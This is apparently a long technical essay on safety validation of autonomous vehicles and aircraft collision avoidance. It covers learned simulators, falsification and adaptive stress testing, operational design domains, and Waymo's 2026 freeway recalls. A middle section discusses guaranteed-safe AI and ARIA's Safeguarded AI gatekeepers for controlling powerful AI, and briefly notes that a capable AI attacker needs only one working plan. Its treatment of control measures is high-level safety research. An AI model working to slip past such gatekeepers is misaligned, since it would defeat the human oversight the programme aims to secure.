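Developers rarely publish what an environment model cost them. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), on a driving simulator from the Chinese phone and car maker, reports data and hardware quantities but no price or staff time. The engineers trained the simulator on 5.4 million driving samples, 3.6 million robot samples and 3.6 million general ones. Only about 78,000 further samples, 0.6% of the total, were included specifically to teach cause and effect, such as what happens in a collision. Simulating a car's seven camera views takes eight graphics processors.

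Xiaomi's simulator is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what a vehicle or robot will observe next from its current observations and actions. The network learns the behavior of road users from recordings, so engineers don't have to write it for each one as they do in a scenario language. Waymo built its own world model on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's model can generate camera and laser data for a tornado, an elephant or a car driving the wrong way, including situations Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well simulated outcomes match real ones.

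Learned models can cover far more situations than engineers could write by hand, but nobody can read a neural network's assumptions the way they can read the line in a scenario program that sets the driver's reaction time. Engineers could generate thousands of emergency stops and measure how late the simulated drivers brake, but this recovers only the assumptions that someone thinks to measure, one at a time.

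Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a learned simulator needs validation as much as the driving software it tests. Most such simulators learn from recordings of human driving, so their predictions are reliable only for actions that human drivers often took. If an automated car stops dead for no visible reason, the simulator may have little basis for predicting what the traffic behind it will do. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

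| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic. |
| L1 | Different actions by the tested car produce correspondingly different results. |
| L2 | The simulator's reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it detects and refuses cases outside them. |
| L3 | When a run fails, developers can tell whether the simulator or the tested software was responsible. |
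| L4 | Within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results in reality. |

They tried the lower levels on two openly available models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, using 400 clips. Vista's video scored as more realistic on the two visual measures, but Vista performed the maneuver it was told to in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% by chance. The simulated car's average distance from its commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. The cars in the two-car example collide 1.83 seconds after the lead car brakes, so Vista's average distance would exceed half a lane's width before the crash.

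Newer simulators may do much better, and the test didn't compare the reactions with real physics. Still, it shows that realistic video isn't evidence that a simulator responds correctly. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, similarly warns that a perfect-looking video may be physically impossible, and that a model that scores well on fixed recordings may drift badly once it runs in a closed loop.

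Xiaomi's engineers tested six versions of their driving software in a simulator and in real cars, and both tests ranked the versions in the same order. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because one test counted failures and the other scored success. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the strength of the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The simulator seems useful for choosing between versions, but a correct ranking doesn't measure how often the best version will crash.

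*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a narrower check of whether driving software makes the same plans from simulated images as from the real images they reproduce. The decision to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames. The software makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a 1% disagreement would affect about one decision a minute. The check did not test whether simulated drivers react as real ones do.

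Developers can also use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. They run some trials both in simulation and in reality, estimate the simulator's bias, and adjust the remaining simulated results. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics research, this method gives a valid confidence interval for real performance and needs 20 to 25% fewer real trials than testing without a simulator, so most of the real trials are still necessary.

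### Guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers have a version of the same dispute. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. They want developers to provide a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of harm. This requires a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification, given the world model. Jackson's formula has the same structure, with the world model as E, the AI as S and the safety specification as R.

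The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by over-approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of supplying one by how much safety they would provide:

- Level 0: there is no world model.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which would include the learned driving models.
- Level 2: a learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people can test against established scientific models.
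- Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate. Instead, the world model can allow each person a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. Pek and others do the same for traffic. Both approaches risk leaving the system with no action that is provably safe.

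Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and give three replies. The first is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but it requires a very small ε. With one-second steps and an error chance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guarantee for one hour is only 70%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an error chance of about 1 in 3.6 million per step. That number also needs evidence, and a Good–Turing estimate from 10,000 events is far too coarse to provide it, because it can be off by 0.8 percentage points.

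The second reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan to work and can revise it along the way, while a proof must cover everything relevant in advance. Humans might also be unable to read the AI's model.

Finally, they reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good argument for models people can audit, but a black-box simulator leaves its assumptions hidden. Strategies also differ in how much they assume. Feeding and oxygen tubes with incompatible connectors are hard to connect wrongly whatever the nurse believes, so the designer doesn't need a model of the nurse.

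To put these ideas into practice, Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency canceled a plan to develop specialized AI for the work because general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

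In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, current director Nora Ammann says the £18 million for that work has gone to modeling and proof tools. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027, focusing first on cybersecurity and moving to control of physical systems as the tools mature.

ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as reasons for starting with software. Software also often has a better-defined interface with its environment than a car does, which leaves less for a model to omit. But the attack on smart cards through their electromagnetic emissions shows that a program's model can also leave out part of its environment. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore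 also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions.

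## Searching simulations for interaction failures

Engineers can find a hidden assumption by running a simulation until something violates it. In the DANSE fire study, random runs revealed a failure nobody had named, but random runs usually miss rare failures. Engineers can instead use a search algorithm that chooses each run based on the result of the last. They have to state what counts as a failure, such as a collision, but not list the ways it could happen.

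### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A pass or fail verdict gives a search algorithm little guidance, because it doesn't distinguish a run that nearly failed from one that was never in danger. Engineers therefore write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and calculate a robustness score for each run. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much.

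Suppose the distance d between two cars must always stay above 2 m. The score is the smallest margin at any time t during the run:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2).

A run with a minimum distance of 3.1 m scores 1.1, and one with a minimum of 1.5 m scores −0.5. If a condition only has to hold at some point, the score is the largest margin during the run. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of their scores.

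That last rule makes the score depend on units. If speed must also stay below 15 m/s, a run with a minimum distance of 3.1 m and a top speed of 14.5 m/s scores 0.5, because the speed margin of 0.5 is smaller than the distance margin of 1.1. In km/h, the speed margin is 1.8, so the score becomes 1.1 and the search will target the distance margin instead.

Falsification is a search for a run with a negative score. If x stands for everything the engineers allow to vary, the algorithm tries to find

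min over x of ρ(x),

and it can stop as soon as the score falls below zero. In the two-car scenario program, x is the gap and the follower's reaction time, and the score works out as gap − 15 × reaction − 2. With a gap of 25 m and a reaction time of 1 second, the run scores 8. Raising the reaction time to 1.4 seconds lowers the score to 2, so the algorithm keeps that change and tries a shorter gap. At 22 m the score is −1 and the search is over. A pass or fail test would have reported two identical passes before the failure.

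### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification algorithm may return a failure that would almost never happen, such as an oncoming car swerving into your lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. It treats the simulation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses an action at each step, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent is the search algorithm, and its actions are disturbances, which are events the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn.

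1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft approaching each other.
2. The algorithm chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator moves forward one step and reports how probable that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The algorithm receives a reward and chooses the next disturbance, until the run ends in a failure or reaches a time limit.
5. Over thousands of runs, the algorithm concentrates on the choices that have led to high total rewards.

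The reward has three parts. A run that ends in failure gets a fixed bonus. A run that ends without failure loses points according to its miss distance, which is how close it came to failure. Every step before the end adds log p, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure path has the highest total. Suppose a collision can result from either ten slightly unusual disturbances in a row, each with probability 0.5, or one rare disturbance with probability 0.0001. The ten together have a probability of about 0.001, so that path scores −6.9, while the path with the rare disturbance scores −9.2.

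The method doesn't need access to the inside of the simulator. Lee and colleagues received the system they tested as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their algorithm chose only the seeds of the random number generator, which fix its random draws. Replaying the same seeds brings the simulation back to the same moment, and the algorithm can then try a different continuation.

### Near collisions between aircraft

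That program was a prototype of ACAS X, a system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration to prevent midair collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. In the simulator, a statistical model drawn from radar data determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions. They followed each instruction perfectly, starting five seconds after receiving it, or three seconds if it changed an earlier one.

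A near collision meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues also searched two simulators at once for encounters that ACAS X handled badly but its predecessor, TCAS, handled well, and for the reverse.

| Search | Starting situations | Runs for each | Situations with a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
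| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The 18 in 100 is not a risk estimate, because the aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together and the algorithm then searched for near collisions. Random sampling with the same computing time as the search found no near collisions. In a separate comparison on 75 million simulated encounters, near collisions were 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

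Several of the failures arose from interactions between parts that each did their job. In one, ACAS X issued a climb instruction to a pilot. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft, which brought them closer. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but because of the pilot's delay, the reversal took effect too late. With TCAS, a similar delay made two aircraft cross in altitude three times, because the pilots were always responding to a situation that had just changed.

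The three-aircraft searches exposed a conflict in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives contradictory messages from the other two, it normally stays level and they go around it. In some of the runs, all three received contradictory messages, and the systems told all three pilots to fly at the same vertical rate, so the aircraft converged without separating in height. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem when Lee and colleagues reported it. That makes the result more useful as evidence, because the search rediscovered a real design problem that the people running it weren't looking for.

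### Collisions that aren't the car's fault

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 40 km/h. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The car followed a simple driving model that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

The search found a collision in each of three setups, but in two of them Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had turned toward the car. In the third, the pedestrian started farther from the road and walked almost straight across. The car was to blame because it did not respond to people beyond the curb and had too little time to brake. Only this collision gave the designers information they could use to improve the car.

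The study also compared two search algorithms. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found more probable collisions than tree search, which records the choices it has tried as a branching tree. Koren and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning also needed far fewer simulator steps, but they multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to represent repeated runs. A single tree search averaged 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps in the three setups, compared with 0.8 to 1 million for deep reinforcement learning. Tree search therefore needed far fewer steps per run in the second setup, the only one where the car was at fault.

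In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried two changes to the reward. One counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set share of the run. The car was blameless in the most common kind of collision found with the original reward, but it had behaved improperly in every collision found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

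The other change gave a bonus for failures unlike those already found. Corso and colleagues tested it with two cars and two pedestrians and counted any approach within half a meter as a failure.

| Failure | Original reward | With a bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

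Counting only improper driving makes sense for a company that wants to fix its own car, but it can miss the accidents that most concern Leveson, in which everyone follows the rules. The collision beside the debris in Phan-Minh and colleagues' example is one such accident, and a search that requires one of the cars to be at fault may discard it. The bonus for variety doesn't have this drawback, and the search that used it found the conflict between the two cars, which the search with the original reward did not find.

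### Learned adversaries and random testing

Recent searches often use diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The network generates sequences of sensor errors, the simulator runs them, and the network then trains on the sequences that came closest to causing a collision. After several rounds, it generates many sequences that cause collisions.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated car crossing an intersection with one other vehicle. The researchers also ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to see what the failures really looked like. When the other vehicle came from the same road as the car, 707 million random runs produced 1,028 collisions, or about one in 690,000. The trained network caused a collision in 21% of its runs. An older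 search method, which assumes that the failures form a single group, found none.

Wang and colleagues also used the random runs to measure how much of the variety of failures the network had captured, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage was between 0.78 and 0.90 for three of the four roads the other vehicle could come from, but only 0.43 for the fourth. A search can therefore find many failures and still miss common kinds, and the team could detect this only because they had the random runs.

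These tests used simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The algorithms could change only the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, and a diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Four of those nine were physically unavoidable by the time the truck needed to brake, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planning software.

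The diffusion model's collisions were much more likely under the assumed sensor errors, and more varied, than those from adaptive stress testing, even though its figure was 3% rather than 95%. Adaptive stress testing tended to find similar collisions, a weakness that *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) attributes to falsification methods in general.

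A failure's estimated probability also depends on whether errors are assumed to be independent from one moment to the next. Suppose a truck crashes if its sensor reads at least one standard deviation too far left for 20 steps in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁶, and a search for likely failures will rank this one near the bottom. But a sensor knocked out of alignment produces this same pattern, and that might happen to one truck in a thousand.

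Language models can also search for failures. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave GPT-5 mini the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of its latest runs, and asked it for the next input. One task was to make a simulated car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds by choosing seven throttle settings and three brake settings. Random inputs failed in all ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each. The language model succeeded on its first run every time, because it could use general knowledge of what a throttle does. A smaller model needed 25 runs on average when given only numbered inputs and scores, compared with 1.4 when also given the names and the requirement.

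GPT-5 mini found violations of 17 of 21 requirements from a competition for falsification tools, using at most 100 runs per attempt. Random testing found violations of 15, using up to 1,500 runs per attempt. On one neural-network controller, random testing found a violation in all ten attempts, after 39 runs on average, while GPT-5 mini found one in only one of ten. GPT-5 mini also never found a violation of two requirements about gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so the score doesn't show which input changes would bring the system closer to a violation. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and larger models generally did better in the study, so current models could probably improve on these results.

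Random testing also stops finding new failures sooner than guided search. In *SafePlanner* (2026), a study of driving software, random inputs exposed four hazardous behaviors, all in the first three hours. Guided search exposed ten and kept finding new ones during the seven-hour test.

However, a high number of collisions does not always mean that the tests are useful. *SaFeR* (2026) compares several generators of dangerous traffic and reports that most collisions from the generator with the highest collision rate were unavoidable, and therefore useless for testing a driver.

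Two other papers criticize the scenes these searches start from. According to *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), most generators take the opening scene from recorded traffic and change only what happens next, but a recorded scene may contain little interaction. The paper's generator adds vehicles to the scene. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual test has one automated vehicle among traffic that the tester controls. Their search puts several automated vehicles in the same scene and rewards varied interactions between them, which reveals dangerous situations that other approaches miss. This matters for emergent hazards because two copies of the same software may respond to each other in ways that scripted traffic would not.

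### New combinations and missing elements

The aircraft study shows that Leveson goes too far in objecting that simulation covers only the conditions its designers thought of. The simulator's designers thought of pilot delay, climb instructions and crossing flight paths, but they didn't have to think of a crossing during the delay. The search algorithm found that combination, in which no component had failed. If many accidents are unforeseen combinations of familiar things, as at Warsaw, search is a good answer to much of the systems theorists' case.

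Search cannot find a failure that depends on an element missing from the simulator. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told the same crew to descend, and the crew followed the controller. Lee and colleagues' simulator could not have reproduced this accident under any choice of disturbances, because it had no controller and its pilots always obeyed TCAS after a delay.

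An element missing from the simulator can also produce false alarms. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to maneuver, but the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. In some of the simulated near collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts, because a real pilot would already know the other aircraft was there.

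Engineers can widen the search by letting the algorithm control more. If it could also decide whether pilots obey the collision-avoidance system, it would find runs like Überlingen even though the model has no controller, just as an unconstrained gap can stand in for a car cutting in. It would also find many runs in which a pilot disobeys for no reason. To rank these runs, the engineers would need to know how often pilots disobey, which depends on factors the simulator still leaves out, such as controllers' instructions.

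### When a search finds nothing

Random testing that finds no failures still gives a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. After 2,000 runs without a collision, Warner and colleagues could be 95% confident that random errors cause a collision in fewer than about 0.15% of runs in that simulator. The other two methods found collisions in the same simulator, so random testing can find no failures even when real faults exist.

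A guided search gives no such limit, because it deliberately doesn't draw situations at their natural frequency. Lee and colleagues say that when their search found no near collision, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A proof covering every run of the model would settle this, but such proofs are difficult to produce for systems as large as ACAS X.

*STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species, where a new species might be a path through the program that no earlier test took. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if random testing has exposed no error so far, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next test will expose one, because an error would itself be something new. The estimate helps testers decide when to stop, but it applies only to further random tests in the same simulator.

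For a guided search, engineers could plant known faults in the software and count how many the search finds. A search that finds 48 of 50 planted faults and no others gives much stronger evidence that the software has no other faults than a search that finds only five. But engineers can plant only faults that the simulator can reveal, so this tests the search algorithm and not the simulation model.

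### Holding out known incidents

Researchers could measure whether search discovers real surprises by hiding known incidents from the people who build the simulator. The rediscovery of the three-aircraft conflict was a small, accidental version of this test. A deliberate version could add a third team to the earlier proposal, in which an STPA team and a verification team receive the same old documents. For each of several dozen incidents, the third team would use those documents to build or choose a simulator, then run search and random testing with equal computing time. Judges who didn't know which method had produced each failure would decide whether any of the failures matched the incident.

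The judges would count unavoidable collisions as false alarms. If the search uses a language model, the incidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the accident reports.

Researchers could enter the recorded events of each missed incident into the simulator by hand to learn whether the search algorithm or the simulator's model caused the miss. Suppose the search finds 12 of 40 incidents, and the simulator can reproduce only 8 of the other 28. A perfect search algorithm would have found 20, and finding the remaining 20 would have required a different simulator.

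## Restricting the conditions in which the system operates

Engineers who can't model something can often keep their system away from it. A robotaxi company with no good model of snow can stop the service when it snows. An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which an automated vehicle should work. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, an ODD may restrict geography, time of day, weather and traffic, among other limits. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a shared vocabulary for describing ODDs, covering scenery such as junctions and roadworks, environmental conditions such as rain and smoke, and dynamic elements such as other traffic.

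In a contract, the ODD belongs to the assumption. If D is the set of behaviors in which the ODD's conditions hold, and A contains the other assumptions, a component M has to satisfy

M ∩ A ∩ D ⊆ G.

A contract that assumes the system stays within its operational design domain (ODD) requires nothing once the system leaves it. The ODD can therefore protect people only if it is described precisely, there is a way to detect when its conditions no longer hold, and there is a safe response when they don't.

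### Leaving the ODD

"Light rain" is too vague for a car to check, so the description of its operational design domain (ODD) needs a limit in millimeters per hour. Conditions the car controls are easy to detect. For example, it can stay off freeways because it chooses its own route. It can't control the weather, but forecasts usually give some warning. A police closure may come without warning and can put the car outside its ODD even if its speed and direction haven't changed.

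At Level 4 of J3016, the level of driverless taxis, the system itself has to reach a "minimal risk condition" when it leaves the ODD, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. Suppose the ODD covers only dry roads, where the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops from 15 m/s in 15 m. If it runs onto ice and can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs

15² / (2 × 1.5) = 75 m.

A proof that the car stops safely on leaving the ODD therefore has to cover ice, even though the engineers excluded ice to avoid modelling it. They still need at least a rough model of the conditions just outside the ODD.

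### How conditions multiply

Suppose engineers distinguish five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four densities of traffic. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. An operational design domain (ODD) that allows only freeways, in dry weather or light rain, leaves 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. These two rules eliminate 90% of the combinations, which is a strong argument for restriction.

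Suppose five drivers are nearby, and each may continue, brake, change lanes or stop. Together they can act in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, and the rules about roads and weather exclude none of them. If the engineers overlooked a fifth behavior, such as weaving slowly across all the lanes, the true number is 5⁵ = 3,125, and the model is missing about two-thirds of the combinations in each of the 24 remaining conditions.

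Restricting a system to certain types of road can also limit the behavior it encounters, since pedestrians rarely cross a freeway. But construction crews work on freeways and police officers stop traffic there, and an operational design domain (ODD) defined as "freeways" includes them unless someone excludes them.

### Accident risk across an ODD

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the risk of an accident varies within an ODD. The model has eight operating conditions, one for each combination of location (at an intersection or between intersections), speed (above or below 15 m/s) and braking (yes or no). Braking means slowing by at least 2 m/s² and represents a hazard the car must respond to. The car moves among these conditions at random, at rates estimated from recordings of human drivers.

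When a hazard appears, the perception system may detect it immediately or miss it for a time. Even if it detects the hazard in time, the driving policy (the software that decides what to do) may fail. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious and one below as minor. A numerical solver then computes the probability of each type of accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of nonstop driving.

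| What can fail | Setting | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy | Failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | About 2% |
| Both | Overlooks 1 in 10,000; policy rate 10⁻⁵ | 1.8% | 3% |
| Both | Overlooks 1 in 10,000; policy rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |

The driving policy's failure rate after timely detection had by far the largest effect. In another set of runs, the researchers made the policy up to a thousand times more likely to fail after a late detection, but the results barely changed because late detections were rare. During fast driving, perception failures caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them, while the reverse was true during slow driving. A company could use such a model to estimate how much risk it would avoid by dropping one condition from its ODD.

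The percentages themselves deserve little trust. The recordings contain 3,111 cases of a car leaving the state of driving fast through an intersection without braking. The car's next state was braking at the intersection while still above 15 m/s in only two of them. From those two cases, the researchers estimated a rate of 1,800 per hour for this transition, the highest of the seven out of that state. According to an appendix, the model initially uses only these rates, not how often each transition occurred. If the final model does the same, it gives this transition a probability of about 25%, compared with 0.06% in the recordings. That would distort how long the car spends in each hazardous condition, and perhaps also the ranking of the conditions.

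Popov and colleagues say the model could grow to tens of thousands of conditions and that the difficulty would be estimating its parameters. That difficulty is severe, because even with eight conditions, seven of the 56 possible transitions never occurred in the data. The 240 combinations above would have 57,360 possible transitions.

The model also treats every hazard as an event outside the car that occurs whether or not the car detects it, and it allows accidents to begin only while the car is braking. A car that creates a hazard by driving past a roadblock fits neither rule.

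### Waymo on the freeway in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Waymo describes the first thirteen cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form companies submit to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The later cases come from the November recall documents, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

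| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the service handled closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall and updated the software |
| October 1 to November 9 | 11 | Left freeways nationwide and issued another recall |

The cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones separating a closed lane from an open one. Waymo gives two possible reasons for the defect: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second would be an interaction failure of the kind Leveson describes, in which a function for avoiding one hazard leads the car into another.

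If the ODD excludes closed lanes, the car still has to detect that it is entering one, and a perception system that misses the cones while driving will probably also miss them while checking the ODD. A separate source of information helps. Waymo's remedy, for example, included improving how it identifies planned construction zones in advance.

Waymo filed the recall of 3,871 vehicles with NHTSA on June 17. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it seemed to be inside one. Freeway driving resumed from June 25, seventeen days after the company's Safety Board decided on the recall.

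Ordinary driving could not have shown in that time that the remedy worked. The thirteen entries happened on only three of the 38 days, or about one day in 13, because several cars running the same software made similar mistakes on the same day. To show with 95% confidence that such days had become ten times rarer, the same fleet would have needed to drive on freeways for about 380 days without an entry. It would have needed somewhat fewer days if the April restriction had kept it off freeways for part of the 38 days. Tests with staged closures could have provided evidence much faster, but only for the kinds of closure that someone thought to stage.

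On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

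The traffic break is a hard case for safe-distance contracts. If the analyst models the patrol cars as ordinary traffic, they are slow vehicles that keep changing lanes, and a car that passes them at a safe distance violates no contract. The people in danger are workers farther along the road, who believe it is empty. To represent this hazard, the model needs a variable for what the police have ordered.

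On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Three of the eleven autumn incidents had happened on November 9, after the two that the DMV cited. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably handles construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

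Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy yet, so it kept its vehicles off freeways in the meantime. It had responded similarly to a problem with flooded roads earlier in the year. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy.

### Whether the restriction removed the interaction

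The other November recall concerned city streets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The recall covers cars that might not stay stopped after an officer signals them to stop.

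The cars had trouble, both on freeways and at intersections, with people who have the authority to override normal traffic rules. Waymo's withdrawal removed this interaction from freeways. It keeps the driverless service out of closed freeway lanes and avoids encounters at freeway speeds, where a car at 65 mph (29 m/s) has nearly four times the kinetic energy of one at 15 m/s. But passengers who used to take the freeway now travel on streets where officers also direct traffic. Researchers would need to know how often robotaxis meet officers per kilometer on each kind of road, and how badly those encounters can end, to work out the net effect.

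Waymo addressed the intersection problem by improving the software instead of restricting the service, and completed the update on November 6. The cars could evidently recognize a signal to stop, but they seem to have lacked a rule that the order still applies when the officer is out of sight. If so, the hazard could have been expressed in a model but had been left out. This supports the contract-based view, although the missing rule became obvious only after a collision.

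Restrictions can also create new interactions. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the police send it down a detour that leads onto a highway it isn't allowed to use. "Obey officers" and "stay off freeways" are both sensible rules, but here the car has to break one. An analyst who composed the two rules with a model of police detours would find the conflict. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) anticipates the opposite problem for automated heavy trucks, which officers may need to direct off the freeway and onto a route they don't normally use.

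California has tried to make the boundary easier to detect by having officials announce it. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can electronically mark an area as closed, and the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. In contract terms, part of the environment now guarantees information the car would otherwise have to infer. The method suits a closure that lasts hours, but a car at 65 mph covers about 3.5 km in two minutes, so the instruction may come too late for a rolling traffic break.

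In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall after one of its vehicles entered a smoke-filled fire scene. Smoke is easier to exclude in an ODD definition than a traffic break, because it is a physical condition that ISO 34503 already lists. But a fire can start on any street inside the ODD, so a map drawn in advance can't exclude it. An official closure could keep the vehicle out if someone declared it before the vehicle arrived. Otherwise the vehicle has to recognize the smoke itself and find somewhere to go, since stopping on the spot might block a fire engine.

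### Where restriction works

A restriction can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every bad interaction. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It achieved this by expanding the service in stages, opening freeways to the public years after city streets. This record is evidence that a limited service can be safer than human driving even while its models of other people are incomplete.

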